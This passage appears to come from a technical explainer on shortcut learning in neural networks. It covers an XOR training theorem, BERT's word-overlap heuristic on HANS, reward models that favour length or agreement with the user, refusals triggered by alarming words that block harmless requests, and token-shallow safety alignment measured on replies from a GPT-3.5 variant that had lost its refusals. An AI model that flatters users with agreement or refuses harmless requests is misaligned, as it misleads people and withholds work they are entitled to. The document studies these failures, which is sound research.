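While the output is near zero, gradient descent mostly strengthens whatever correlates with the label. The average of y·x₃ is (1 − λ) − λ = 1 − 2λ, or 0.8 at λ = 0.1. Although x₁ and x₂ together determine the label, each equals it exactly half the time, so the averages of y·x₁ and y·x₂ are both zero.

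In a very short phase at the start of training, each unit's weight on x₃ comes to have the same sign as its output weight. Some weights on x₃ start with the opposite sign and must cross zero. After this phase, units that push the output up respond to x₃ = +1, and units that push it down respond to x₃ = −1.

After that the weight on x₃ grows exponentially. The gradient on this weight is proportional to a(½ − λ), and the gradient on a is roughly proportional to the weight on x₃, so each speeds up the other's growth. With λ = 0.1 and the learning rate of 0.05 that LaBonte and Muthukumar used in their simulations, both grow by about 2% per step, so they double every 35 steps and grow a hundredfold in about 230.

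The XOR part of a unit's weights can also grow exponentially, but it starts far behind. It receives a useful gradient only from examples on which x₁ and x₂ determine whether the unit switches on. At the start, the many noise inputs usually determine this, so the fraction of useful examples is on the order of 1/√d, or roughly a tenth when d = 100. By the end of this phase, the network's output has the same sign as x₃ on nearly all examples.

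### How large margins hold XOR back

The remaining phase takes up most of the training. The examples the network still gets wrong now have the largest losses, but this is not enough to shift training toward them. The reason involves the margin of an example, y·f(x), which is positive when the network is right and large when it is confidently right. In the logistic loss, an example with margin m contributes to the gradient with weight 1/(1 + eᵐ), so examples with a large positive margin contribute very little.

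Once x₃ dominates, majority examples have a margin near some value γ and minority examples have a margin near −γ. Majority examples push the weight on x₃ up, and minority examples push it down. For λ = 0.1, these are the sizes of the two pushes as γ grows:

| γ | Weight of each majority example | Weight of each minority example | Total majority push (× 0.9) | Total minority push (× 0.1) | Net push on x₃ |
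|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | +0.40 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.24 | 0.07 | +0.17 |
| 2.2 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.10 | −0.05 |

The pushes balance at γ = ln((1 − λ)/λ), which is ln 9, or about 2.2. Each minority example then has nine times the weight of a majority example, but there are one-ninth as many of them.

XOR would be right on both groups, so both contribute gradient towards learning it, and the sum of their contributions limits how fast the model can learn it. This sum falls from 0.50 at the start to 0.18 at the balance point. In general, the sum at the balance point is 2λ(1 − λ), so if the minority is very small, almost no gradient is left for learning XOR.

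A large weight on x₃ also hinders learning XOR because x₃ alone then determines which units are active. The same units are active for all examples that share a value of x₃, so on those examples the network is a linear function of its inputs and cannot compute XOR. A unit can contribute to XOR only if its weight on x₃ is small enough for x₁ and x₂ to switch it on and off.

By the theorem, after about as much training as XOR would need if x₃ carried no information, accuracy is, with probability close to 1, at least 1 − d^(−C) on the majority and at most d^(−C) on the minority, for a large constant C. These accuracies tend to 1 and 0 as the number of inputs, d, grows. The result covers widths from a power of log d up to a power of d, so adding units within that range does not lead the network to use XOR.

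### What happens when exceptions are less rare

The theorem requires λ to shrink faster than 1/log d as the number of inputs, d, grows, so exceptions to the easy rule must become very rare. Only the last phase of the proof needs this condition. The easy feature still grows exponentially early on when λ is fixed.

For a fixed λ, LaBonte and Muthukumar give preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns XOR. The weight on x₃ overshoots the balance point and then shrinks, which lets some units learn XOR. In simulations with 100 inputs and ten hidden units, this happened at around step 500 when λ was large enough. In a run with the same settings but λ = 0.1, XOR was strongly suppressed. When the network did learn XOR, some units computed it while others still followed x₃, so the easy feature persisted even in networks that classified both groups of examples perfectly.

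In a simplified model of a single unit, the XOR weight grows at a rate of 2λ(1 − λ) ln((1 − λ)/λ) once the easy feature has settled. This rate is about 0.40 at λ = 0.1, 0.09 at λ = 0.01 and 0.014 at λ = 0.001, so making exceptions a hundred times rarer slows the learning of XOR by a factor of almost 30. The model probably underestimates how long learning takes, because it leaves out the effect of x₃ on which units are active.

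The setting differs from practical training in several other ways. It has one core feature and one easy feature, inputs of ±1 and a new batch of examples at every step, and the network starts from random weights. The core feature is free of noise, which is often not the case in real data. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* lists greater noise in the relevant features as another reason models learn shortcuts. Suppose a network reads the core feature correctly 80% of the time and the easy feature is right 90% of the time, with independent errors. When the two disagree, the easy feature is right 69% of the time, so even the statistically best classifier would follow it, and only reliance on the easy feature beyond that level counts as shortcut bias.

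### Word overlap in language inference

The best-known language example, from natural language inference, has proportions close to those in the calculation above. In this task, a model predicts whether a premise implies a hypothesis. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models answered yes whenever all the words of the hypothesis appeared in the premise. They built HANS, a test set of 30,000 sentence pairs on which this rule and two narrower versions of it are right half the time.

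The most capable of their four models was BERT, a language model that had learned from a very large body of text before training on MNLI, a standard inference dataset with 392,702 examples. It scored 84% on MNLI's own test set. On HANS, where guessing gives 50%, it did as follows:

| Heuristic | A pair it gets wrong | MNLI examples for and against | BERT when the heuristic is right | BERT when it is wrong |
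|---|---|---|---|---|
| All words of the hypothesis are in the premise | The doctor was paid by the actor. / The doctor paid the actor. | 2,158 and 261 | 95% | 16% |
| The hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise | The doctor near the actor danced. / The actor danced. | 1,274 and 72 | 99% | 4% |
| The hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran. / The artist slept. | 1,004 and 58 | 98% | 16% |

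The word-overlap rule fails in 261 of 2,419 cases, so λ is about 0.11. Even that overstates the evidence against the rule, because in 133 of the exceptions the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks. A model can handle those with another easy rule, such as answering "contradiction" whenever a negation disappears. Without them, λ is about 0.06.

Difficulty alone does not seem to explain BERT's errors on HANS. People also found HANS harder than MNLI, but the 95 crowd workers whom McCoy and colleagues tested did about equally well whether the first sentence entailed the second (75% correct) or not (77%), whereas almost all of BERT's errors followed the heuristic.

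BERT had the capacity to learn the right rule. Other work had found that it could tell subjects from objects, yet it scored 0% on pairs that only swapped the two. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 examples built like those in HANS to the training data, about 8% of the original number, BERT's accuracy rose to 100% in every category, and its MNLI score hardly changed. A simpler model with no access to word order still scored only 26% on the word-overlap exceptions after the same retraining, because it was limited by what it could represent.

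Part of BERT's improvement may have come from memorising the sentence templates. On sentences from a different dataset that also break the overlap rule, its accuracy rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. So the new examples weakened the heuristic but did not fully replace it.

### What later models do

Ordinary training still produces the same result in BERT. In *UNMASK* (2026), BERT's accuracy over three training runs averaged 9.5%, 1.4% and 5.3% on the HANS pairs where the three heuristics fail. Among methods designed to remove a heuristic, the best one that kept accuracy high on the other pairs raised these figures to 55.5%, 19.3% and 34.7%. The first figure varied widely between runs, and the other two were still well below chance.

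Large language models can be tested on HANS without training on MNLI. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) tested Llama 3.1 and Mistral base models on HANS and four other inference benchmarks. Accuracy on HANS was poor with no worked examples in the prompt and much better with a few. Almost no HANS text appeared in the training data checked, so memorised test items are an unlikely explanation. However, the paper reports overall accuracy, and a score near 50% reveals little about the heuristic, because a model would score about 50% on HANS either by always answering yes or by guessing.

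*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) reports how much of their above-chance accuracy several large models keep when nouns are removed from inference problems. On MNLI, GPT-4o kept 56%, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 49% and Mistral Large 3 36%. On ANLI, a benchmark of examples collected specifically to defeat existing models, the three kept only 23% to 26%. These figures do not measure reliance on heuristics directly, because a sentence without nouns still contains information, such as negations and verbs. But the gap between the benchmarks suggests that MNLI has more clues that remain without the nouns.

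Chen and colleagues check word overlap in recent models more directly with JustLogic, a test in which a model reads premises and decides whether a statement is true, false or uncertain. The premises combine real sentences into arguments that are usually false in the real world, so general knowledge is little help. For an "uncertain" item, the statement is a sentence on the same topic that does not appear in the premises, so missing overlap can reveal the answer. A rule based only on word overlap scored 71.8%, close to the human average of 73.0%.

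GPT-5.5, the most accurate model tested, scored 88.8% overall, and 85.1% and 83.2% in two checks where the overlap rule cannot help. The older GPT-4o scored 65.6% overall, but only 51.0% and 55.1% in the same checks. GPT-5.5 apparently gets most of its accuracy from something other than overlap. The comparison with people is rough because the human average comes from only 18 participants with seven questions each.

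Models still rely on other easy features, such as whether a sentence describes a plausible event. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tested models on plausible and implausible versions of sentences with clauses nested inside one another. A model that follows the grammar should do equally well on both. Without extended reasoning, the median gap in favour of plausible sentences was 26.8 percentage points for Claude, 22.6 for Gemini and 14.6 for DeepSeek.

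Extended reasoning reduced this gap for some questions and widened it for others. At the fourth level of complexity, Gemini without extended reasoning scored 70.2% on easy questions about plausible sentences and 37.3% on implausible ones. With extended reasoning, it scored 91.0% and 74.7%. On medium questions, the gap grew from about 8 points to 33 because reasoning helped far more with the plausible sentences. These models are no longer the newest, but the result suggests that extended reasoning may not remove a heuristic.

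### Reward models that favour length, style or agreement

Training a reward model is much like training the classifier in the theorem. Both use a logistic loss, and the reward model's margin is the difference between its scores for the two replies.

Suppose that people prefer the longer reply in 90% of the training comparisons. A reward model that only checks which reply is longer will rank 90% of new comparisons correctly, but it will be wrong whenever the shorter reply is better. By the same calculation as before, its score for the longer reply will settle about 2.2 above its score for the shorter one. The same applies to headings, bullet points or a confident tone if they accompany better replies often enough. The 90% is only an illustration, and the actual correlation differs between datasets. Raters also disagree, which adds noise to the core feature but not to length.

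Deciding when to reward agreement with the user is another XOR problem, like deciding when to reward refusals, because the reward should be high when a reply agrees with a true claim or corrects a false one. But if users are right in 90% of the comparisons, rewarding agreement alone ranks 90% of them correctly. Agreement is also usually easy to detect from the text, while judging the claim may take expert knowledge. A reward model that learns the easier rule will score agreement above correction even when the user is wrong.

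A surface heuristic does more harm in a reward model than in an ordinary classifier, because the policy trains on the reward model's scores. If longer replies score higher, the policy will write longer replies, even when the extra length doesn't improve them. Length then becomes a worse predictor of quality, and measuring the reward model's accuracy on the original comparisons will not reveal this.

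What counts as an error also depends on what the reward model is for. If raters choose longer replies even when the longer replies are no better, a model that favours length predicts their choices correctly but measures quality poorly. Collecting more comparisons from the same raters cannot correct the poor measurement, because the mistake is in the labels.

To separate these cases, a tester can write pairs in which the better reply is shorter, plainer or less agreeable, and have experts confirm which reply is better. The tester can then report accuracy on these pairs separately from accuracy on pairs in which the better reply is longer, more elaborate or more agreeable. As with HANS, high accuracy on one group and low accuracy on the other would indicate a heuristic, while similar accuracy on both would point to general difficulty.

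### Refusals triggered by wording

A model trained to refuse harmful requests can learn a similar rule about words. Safety training might use 500 harmful and 500 harmless requests, with an alarming word such as "kill" or "bomb" in 450 of the harmful ones and 50 of the harmless ones. Refusing whenever such a word appears would then be correct for 900 of the 1,000 requests, so λ is again 0.1.

As in the bath-bomb example, a model following this rule refuses some harmless requests and answers dangerous ones that avoid the alarming words. XSTest, a public set of test prompts, targets the first mistake. It combines harmless requests that contain alarming words with similarly worded unsafe requests. A model that reacts only to the words will refuse both kinds, so it will look perfect on the unsafe half and fail the harmless half, as BERT did on the two halves of HANS. Testing for the second mistake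 requires harmful requests without alarming words, which a test of excessive refusal doesn't need to include.

The ratio of the two mistakes changes when people start using the model, because most real requests are harmless. If the rates from the example hold and one request in a thousand is harmful, then 100,000 requests include 100 harmful ones, and the model refuses 90 of them. It also refuses 9,990 of the 99,900 harmless ones. About 99% of its refusals are then mistakes, although the same rule was right 90% of the time in the training data.

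The theorem assumes random initial weights, but safety training starts from a model that may already distinguish a bomb from a bath bomb. The theorem alone therefore does not establish that large language models learn such rules. HANS is more relevant evidence because BERT also started with useful knowledge of grammar and still came to rely on word overlap after training on data in which overlap usually gave the right answer.

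Contrasting examples are the natural remedy, and an experiment with HANS suggests that they need to cover both kinds of exception. McCoy and colleagues left out training examples in which a passive sentence implied the hypothesis, but kept many in which it did not. BERT then scored 0% on the missing kind, probably because it had learned to answer no to every passive premise. Safety training that adds only harmless requests with alarming words could similarly teach a model that those words mean a request is safe. Adding harmful requests both with and without those words would make the words a poor guide to whether a request is safe or harmful.

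## What added layers do to surface heuristics

The usual remedy for a surface heuristic is different training data, such as the contrasting examples that weakened BERT's reliance on word overlap. Extra layers let a network represent more complicated rules, but whether this reduces the need for such data depends on what the smaller network lacked. If the smaller network could already represent the core rule, extra layers can increase reliance on the easy feature. If the core rule takes more successive steps than the smaller network can perform, extra layers can let the network represent it, although training still has to find it.

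### A prominent feature and a more accurate one

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two properties of a feature. Predictivity is how often the feature alone gives the right label. Availability is how easily a network can extract the feature from its input. In a photograph of a bird, the background may be more available than the bird because it fills more of the picture, even if the bird predicts the label better.

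Artificial data made it possible to vary the two properties separately. Each example has a label y of +1 or −1, a shortcut value z_s and a core value z_c. Within each class, the two values follow bell curves centred at yμ_s and yμ_c, with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.6. The sign of each value serves as a guess at the label, and the value's predictivity ρ is the probability that this guess is correct, P(sign(z) = y). Setting μ_c to 1.28 makes the core value 90% predictive, and setting μ_s to 1.04 makes the shortcut value 85% predictive.

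The network receives a list of 100 numbers that mixes the two values:

x = α_s z_s w_s + α_c z_c w_c

Here w_s and w_c are random unit vectors, and α_s and α_c are the amplifications. Raising α_s makes the shortcut more prominent in the input without making it more accurate. Amplification also represents repetition, since a feature that appears in many parts of the input has a larger total effect on it.

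Hermann and colleagues measure shortcut bias against the statistically best classifier, which also makes some use of the shortcut. With outputs ŷ written as +1 or −1, their formulas are:

reliance = |average of ŷ · sign(z_s)| − |average of ŷ · sign(z_c)|

shortcut bias = reliance of the network − reliance of the best classifier

The averages cover 900 test points on an even grid of z_s and z_c values. A classifier that uses only the shortcut has a reliance of +1, and one that uses only the core feature has −1.

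When the core feature is 90% predictive and the shortcut feature is 85% predictive, the best classifier gives the core value about 2.5 times the weight of the shortcut value. Its reliance is about −0.67 and its accuracy is about 90.7%. A weighted sum with a reliance of 0 would have a shortcut bias of 0.67 and an accuracy of about 90.0%. A large shortcut bias can therefore lower accuracy on ordinary test data by less than one percentage point.

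### Bias rose with the number of layers

Hermann and colleagues first trained ReLU networks with eight layers of 128 units on 3,200 examples. When the shortcut and core features were both 90% predictive, the networks relied more on whichever was more amplified. With enough amplification, they relied more on the shortcut even when it was less predictive. One network, whose decision boundary the researchers plotted, had a shortcut bias of 0.53.

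The depth experiment kept the core feature at 90% and the shortcut at 85%, amplified the shortcut 64 times as much as the core feature, and trained networks with different numbers of layers and units. The average bias over ten runs rose with the number of layers. The paper presents this result as a heatmap without numbers, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

The smaller networks could represent the right rule, because the best classifier for these data is a weighted sum of the inputs, which a network with no hidden layer can compute. The experiment therefore isolates which rule training tends to produce. It does not establish what extra layers would do if the core feature required a long computation.

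In another experiment, they made the core feature harder to extract by passing its values through a random network with one or more layers of tanh units, a smooth alternative to ReLUs. A classifier had to undo this processing to recover the feature. Networks preferred the less processed feature even though both features had the same amplification. The experiment varied the amount of processing but not the number of layers in the classifier, which leaves open whether a deeper classifier would recover more of the core feature.

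Networks with ReLU or tanh units also had a larger bias toward the shortcut than networks with linear units when the features were equally predictive and the shortcut was amplified 32 times as much. A single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce a bias.

### Why linear networks largely escape the bias

Hermann and colleagues explain the difference between linear and ReLU networks with a mathematical approximation called the neural tangent kernel. Training a very wide two-layer network is approximately the same as kernel regression, which predicts a new input's label from its similarity to the training inputs. The kernel is the formula for this similarity. Each kernel has a set of basic patterns, its eigenfunctions, and the trained predictor is a mixture of them.

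For a linear network, the similarity of two inputs is their inner product. If each class forms a tight cluster, this kernel has only one pattern with any weight:

φ(x) = ⟨Aμ, x⟩ / ‖Aμ‖²

A contains the two amplifications and μ contains the two class centres, so Aμ is the centre of the positive class as the network receives it. The next step in the theory is to change the amplification of one feature slightly and see how the predictor changes. With a single pattern, this can make the predictions larger or smaller but cannot alter their shape, so the predictor is equally sensitive to both features, whatever their amplifications.

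The kernel of a ReLU network has two such patterns in the approximation that Hermann and colleagues use. One is the linear pattern above. The other also depends on the length of the input and on the square of the cosine of its angle to the class centre. Changing an amplification now alters the proportions in which the two patterns mix, so the shape of the predictor changes too. The result favours the more amplified feature when:

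(α_s²μ_s² − α_c²μ_c²)(α_s − α_c) > 0

When the shortcut is the more amplified feature, it gains the advantage if α_sμ_s > α_cμ_c, where α is a feature's amplification and μ is its centre. If the shortcut's centre is 1.04 and the core feature's is 1.28, the shortcut needs about 1.24 times the core feature's amplification. A shortcut that is only 60% predictive has a centre of 0.25, but it can still gain the advantage with about five times the core feature's amplification.

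This condition gives the direction of the bias but little information about its size. The difference between the two sensitivities first appears in the ninth derivative of the measure, so it could be very small for modest changes in amplification. The proof also relies on tight clusters and a quadratic approximation to the ReLU kernel. It covers only two-layer networks, so it explains why nonlinear units introduce a bias but not why the bias kept rising as Hermann and colleagues added layers.

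The analysis suggests that a reward model with more layers could rely more heavily on the length of a reply, even if correctness were the better guide to quality. Length and style are visible throughout the text, while a factual mistake may depend on a single number, so length would be highly available to the model. Testing this would require reward models that differ only in their number of layers.

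### Pattern strength, connections and pretraining

In images, an object's size can act as amplification. Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, on pictures of a circle and a square in which each shape's colour indicated the label. When the circle covered four times as much of the picture as the square, the network relied too much on the circle's colour, even when the square's colour was the more accurate guide. In the waterbird task, networks classified birds on misleading backgrounds more accurately after training on images in which the birds were larger, patches of the background were missing, or the background was grey. None of these changes altered the number of layers.

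Hermann and colleagues also tested a 50-layer ResNet pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They concluded that pretraining helped, but the network was still sensitive to changes in the background. Comparing it with ResNet-18 does not isolate the effect of added layers, because the 18-layer network started from random weights.

Even a very rare pattern can affect a network if the pattern is strong enough. In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) added an artificial pattern to a few training images from one class. They added the same pattern to test images and counted how often the predicted probability of that class rose by more than one divided by the number of classes. In datasets of 50,000 images or more, random noise across the whole image had a clear effect after appearing in only one to three training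 images. Across seven patterns, the correlation between a pattern's strength and its effect ranged from 0.84 to 0.98, depending on the dataset.

Yang and colleagues also tested plain networks with one or two hidden layers and a small convolutional network on pictures of digits and clothing. On colour photographs, they tested a 16-layer convolutional network and ResNets with 20, 34 and 110 layers. Changing the architecture did not stop networks from learning rare patterns, and networks with more parameters did not always learn them more easily. Because the plain networks and the ResNets learned from different datasets, these experiments do not show whether ResNets are better at ignoring rare patterns. Penalising large weights or adding noise to the inputs reduced the effect with little loss of accuracy, but neither eliminated it.

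The way units connect can also rule out a heuristic, as convolution would have done for location in the star and moon example.

### Heuristics do not sit in one layer

If a heuristic occupied a single layer, developers might be able to retrain only that layer. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) tested this idea on four types of vision network. They divided each network into six blocks of layers and used three image datasets, each in a clean and a skewed version. In one skewed version, a faint handwritten digit in the corner of each image usually matched the image's class.

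One method trains part of a network on clean data and the rest on skewed data, then measures the error on clean test images. It distinguishes two ways a block can contribute to a heuristic. A block can encode the easy feature, which makes the rest of the network more likely to use it, or lose the core feature, which leaves the rest of the network with less information about it.

Suppose that the error is 10% after fully clean training and 30% after fully skewed training, and consider the early blocks:

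| Early blocks learn from | Later blocks learn from | Error on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| Clean data | Clean data | 10% |
| Clean data | Skewed data | 18% |
| Skewed data | Clean data | 15% |
| Skewed data | Skewed data | 30% |

Replacing skewed early blocks with clean ones lowers the error from 30% to 18% while the later blocks still learn from skewed data. Encoding in the early blocks therefore accounts for 12 of the 20 added points. When only the early blocks learn from skewed data, the error is 15%, so forgetting in those blocks accounts for 5 points. These two figures measure different things and need not sum to 20.

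In the real experiments, no single block accounted for the whole increase in error. Early layers mostly encoded the easy feature, and later layers mostly lost the core feature. The contributions of individual blocks also did not simply sum to the total, which suggests that the interaction between blocks matters. The pattern varied so much between datasets and architectures that Tsoy and Konstantinov recommend choosing layer-specific remedies for each case. The experiments used image classifiers, so the division between early and later layers may not carry over to language models.

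### Tasks that require a series of steps

Extra layers are more useful when the core rule requires many successive operations. A standard example is state tracking, in which a system reads a sequence of inputs and records its current state. An automaton does this with a fixed set of states and a rule q_t = δ(q_{t−1}, σ_t), where σ_t is the input at step t and q_t is the state that follows.

Parity is the simplest case. Suppose a lamp is initially off, and each input of 1 toggles it while each 0 leaves it alone. After each of the inputs 1, 0, 1, 1, the lamp is on, on, off and on, respectively. It is on whenever the number of ones so far is odd.

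Applying the rule to T inputs one at a time takes T steps. A transformer, the architecture behind most language models, processes all the inputs in parallel and usually has far fewer layers than there are inputs. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) asked how a transformer could compute the right states with so few layers. They call a solution a "shortcut" if its number of layers grows more slowly than T. They look for networks whose width grows at most polynomially, to exclude solutions that store every possible answer.

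One such solution combines neighbouring inputs in pairs. For parity, it works like this:

| Stage | Values |
|---|---|
| Eight inputs | 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 |
| After combining pairs | 1, 0, 1, 0 |
| After combining again | 1, 1 |
| After combining once more | 0 |

The final 0 is correct because there are six ones. Each round halves the number of values, so 100 inputs take seven rounds and a million inputs take 20. The same method works for every automaton if the network treats each input as a table that lists the next state for each current state. Combining two tables gives another table of the same size, which describes the effect of both inputs in order. Liu and colleagues prove that a transformer can compute the state at every position this way, with the number of layers proportional to log T and a width that grows at most with the square of the number of states.

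Many automata need even fewer layers. A transformer can compute parity with one layer. Attention averages the inputs, which reveals how many ones there are, and the rest of the layer converts the count into odd or even. The Krohn–Rhodes theorem shows that a large class of automata, called solvable automata, can be broken into counters that wrap around like a clock and memory cells that inputs can overwrite. A transformer can handle each component with one layer, so the number of layers depends on the number of states but not on the length of the input. But the width can grow exponentially or faster with the number of states.

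| Task | Layers that suffice |
|---|---|
| Any automaton | On the order of log T |
| Any solvable automaton | A number that depends on its states but not on T |
| Parity | 1 |
| Position of a walker on a line with a wall at each end | 2, for any T and any length of line |

The exceptions are the non-solvable automata. One example tracks the order of five objects in a row as each input rearranges them. It has 120 states, one for each possible order, and does not break down into counters and memory cells. A transformer with a fixed number of layers, polynomial width and limited numerical precision cannot track the order for inputs of every length unless TC⁰ and NC¹, two classes of circuits that theorists believe to be different, are the same. The method of combining pairs still works, but it needs more layers as the input grows.

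### What trained transformers learned

To see whether training finds such solutions, Liu and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using random sequences of 100 inputs. Training used at most a million sequences, far too few for the networks to memorise every possible sequence.

For every automaton, the best of 20 runs exceeded 99% accuracy on new sequences of the same kind. This result is compatible with the theory even for the non-solvable automata, because the theory rules out a fixed number of layers only for sufficiently long inputs. More complex automata, in which input order matters, needed more layers. The successful networks had at most 16 layers for 100 inputs, so they must have processed several inputs per layer. For the walker on a line, some attention heads located the most recent contact with a wall, as the two-layer construction does.

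Results varied widely between runs, and some networks became less accurate as training continued. The best of 20 runs is therefore good evidence that training can find a solution with few layers, but weak evidence that it usually will.

The parity networks had a more serious weakness. In training, each bit was a one with probability ½, so about 99.8% of the sequences contained between 35 and 65 ones. Accuracy fell when Liu and colleagues changed the proportion of ones, and it was lower for counts that were rare in training. This suggests that the networks counted the ones and had learned which counts were odd and which were even. The answer alternates at every count, much like the sawtooth function, so learning it for familiar counts does not determine what the network does at unfamiliar ones.

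Accuracy also dropped on sequences longer than those in training. An LSTM, a recurrent network that updates an internal memory after each input, remained perfectly accurate in both tests. It also learned more reliably when the training data included only a few of the intermediate states.

### Efficient solutions and unreliable ones

A shortcut in Liu and colleagues' sense can be exact. Combining pairs, for example, gives the right parity for every sequence with fewer layers than a step-by-step method. BERT's word-overlap rule is a shortcut in Geirhos and colleagues' sense because it fails when the data change.

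The trained parity networks fit both descriptions, because they used fewer layers by counting and failed on unfamiliar counts. Their failure differs from BERT's because the number of ones determines parity, whereas word overlap only correlates with the right answer. The parity networks relied on a valid feature but learned the correct output for only some counts, so training on sequences with more varied counts should help them handle a wider range. BERT needed examples in which word overlap gave the wrong answer.

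Adding layers might not solve the parity problem. A transformer with 100 layers could apply the rule to one input per layer instead of counting, but counting gives the same answers on the training data, so the data don't favor the step-by-step method. Liu and colleagues did not test networks that deep. They obtained a step-by-step solution by having the transformer output its intermediate results.

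### Writing the steps out instead of adding layers

A scratchpad is text in which a model records intermediate results before its final answer, similar to a language model's chain of thought. To compute parity, the transformer reads the latest state and the next input on each pass, then writes their exclusive-or as the new state. Each step requires very few layers.

Each token the model writes carries the result from the last layer of one pass to the first layer of the next. A four-layer transformer that writes 100 states therefore passes information through as many as 400 layers in succession, although it has only four layers of weights. This takes longer than a single pass because the model must make 100 passes one after another.

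Liu and colleagues combined a scratchpad with attention that favours recent tokens. The resulting transformers computed parity with perfect accuracy when the proportion of ones changed and when sequences were longer than those in training. This is strong evidence that they did not need more layers to learn a reliable rule. However, the training supplied the correct intermediate states, which are often unavailable for more realistic tasks.

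A scratchpad also doesn't determine which feature the model uses at each step. Writing out more steps helps when a rule is too long to apply in one pass, but a model can write a long argument and still base its answer on an easy feature, as in the tests with planted signals.

A policy that writes text can record intermediate results before it answers, but a reward model usually scores a response in a single pass. Its number of layers therefore limits how many successive operations it can perform. Developers could train a reward model to write an assessment before giving its score.

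### How language models use their layers

A large language model has dozens of layers, but it may not use them for longer computations. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) investigated this in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, mainly with Llama 3.1 70B. Each layer adds its output to a running total, called the residual stream, which the next layer reads.

Researchers compared the size of each layer's contribution with the size of the running total it is added to. The relative contribution dropped sharply around the middle of the network and rose again only in the last few layers. When they skipped a single layer in the second half, the computations for later tokens changed little, but the prediction for the current token did change. They concluded that the first half gathers and combines information, while the second half mostly refines the probabilities of the next token.

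If a model used its layers to build up an answer step by step, it should use later layers more for harder problems. Csordás and colleagues tested this with mathematics problems of different difficulty and with questions that require several facts in a row. For each problem, they calculated an average layer number, weighted by how much each layer affected later computations. This average did not increase with difficulty or with the number of facts.

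They also compared two Qwen 2.5 models, with 1.5 billion and 14 billion parameters. For every pair of layers, they fitted a linear map that predicts the larger model's internal values from the smaller model's. Layers at the same relative position matched best, such as those halfway through each model. This suggests that the larger model spreads similar computations over more layers instead of adding new stages at the end.

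If extra layers mostly refine the same computation, they are unlikely to replace a heuristic with a different rule. The evidence is indirect because Csordás and colleagues did not test for heuristics. Most of their measurements used ten mathematics problems, and their comparison across difficulty levels used 20 per level. A linear map can also predict most of a model's internal values and still miss a rule that matters only on the unusual inputs that expose heuristics.

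Other results in the same paper suggest that the training data and objective influence how a transformer uses its layers. Models trained from scratch on arithmetic used more layers for later steps, while a pretrained Llama model that had been fine-tuned did not do so on most of the examples tested. The effect was stronger when training required the models to predict only the answers, not the questions. On one set of longer problems, this change raised the accuracy of a standard transformer from 41% to 48%, and that of MoEUT, an architecture that reuses the same layers, from 36% to 63%.

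Csordás and colleagues found that among 132 base models on a public leaderboard, those with more layers tended to perform better, even after adjusting for other measures of size. But these models also differ in their training data and methods, and we can't tell from a leaderboard score whether a model learned the core rule or a heuristic that usually gives the same answer. A direct test would be to train models with different numbers of layers on the same data, adjust their widths to keep the number of parameters equal, and compare them on examples where the easy feature points to the wrong answer.

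### When extra layers can remove a heuristic

Suppose a reward model reads the log of an agent that works with five files, one of them confidential. Commands in the log swap the files' names, and at the end the agent emails one file to a stranger. The reward should be low if that file is the confidential one, so the reward model has to track the confidential file's name through every swap. This is the same problem as tracking five objects in a row as they swap places. An easier method is to assume that the confidential file still has its original name, which might be right in 90% of the training logs.

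If the reward model has too few layers to track the swaps in one pass, the easy rule may be the best it can learn. Collecting more logs in which the name changes will make the easy rule less accurate but will not let the model represent the right one. Extra layers could help, and the number required grows slowly with the number of swaps. A thousand swaps take about ten rounds of combining pairs, although each round may take more than one layer.

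A large language model probably has enough layers for this task, but it could still learn the easy rule. If only 10% of the logs contain exceptions, success on the majority would leave little gradient for learning the core rule, as in the XOR theorem. More layers would not make the exceptions more common. If the original name appears on almost every line of the log, the experiments of Hermann and colleagues suggest that extra layers could even increase the model's reliance on it. It would be better to train on many more logs in which the confidential file changes its name, or to have the model write down the file's current name after each swap.

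On HANS, new training examples were enough to correct the surface heuristics in BERT but not in the simpler model, which had no access to word order. More layers would not have helped that model either, because it needed a way to represent word order.

In Wang and colleagues' ant maze, adding layers seemed to stop the critic from relying on straight-line distance as a heuristic. The four-layer critic may have been too shallow to represent the route around the wall, or it may have been deep enough but training failed to find suitable weights.

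## How safety training comes to act mainly on the first few tokens

Qi and colleagues define token-shallow alignment as alignment that changes the base model's output distribution mainly over the first few tokens, enough to produce a basic refusal. The definition sets no cutoff, so alignment can be more or less shallow in this sense.

### Measuring the change at each position

To find where training changed a model, researchers give the base model and the aligned model the same prompt x and the same partial reply, then compare their predictions for the next token. The per-token KL divergence at position k is:

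D(k) = Σᵥ π_aligned(v | x, y_<k) · ln[π_aligned(v | x, y_<k) / π_base(v | x, y_<k)]

Here y_<k is the reply before position k, and the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary.

In a simple example, each possible first token either begins a refusal or does not. If the base model begins a refusal 5% of the time and the aligned model 99% of the time, D(1) is 0.99 ln(0.99/0.05) + 0.01 ln(0.01/0.95), or about 2.9. Forty tokens later, the base model might give some word a probability of 55% and the aligned model 60%. With all other words grouped together, the divergence there is only 0.005. Averaging D(k) over many prompts gives a curve that, for a token-shallow model, starts high and soon drops close to zero.

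The result depends on the replies used to compare the two models. An aligned model rarely writes harmful answers, so Qi and colleagues generated them with a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that no longer refused, one for each of 330 harmful instructions from the HEx-PHI benchmark. The divergence at position 40 therefore reflects how differently the two models continue a harmful answer that is already well under way. Measuring it on refusals would reveal much less, because a base model also tends to continue a refusal that has already begun. The two models' predictions would then be similar late in the reply even if the safety training were deep.

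### Two ways to make harmful replies rare

The probability of a harmful reply h can be split into two factors, one for its first token and one for the rest:

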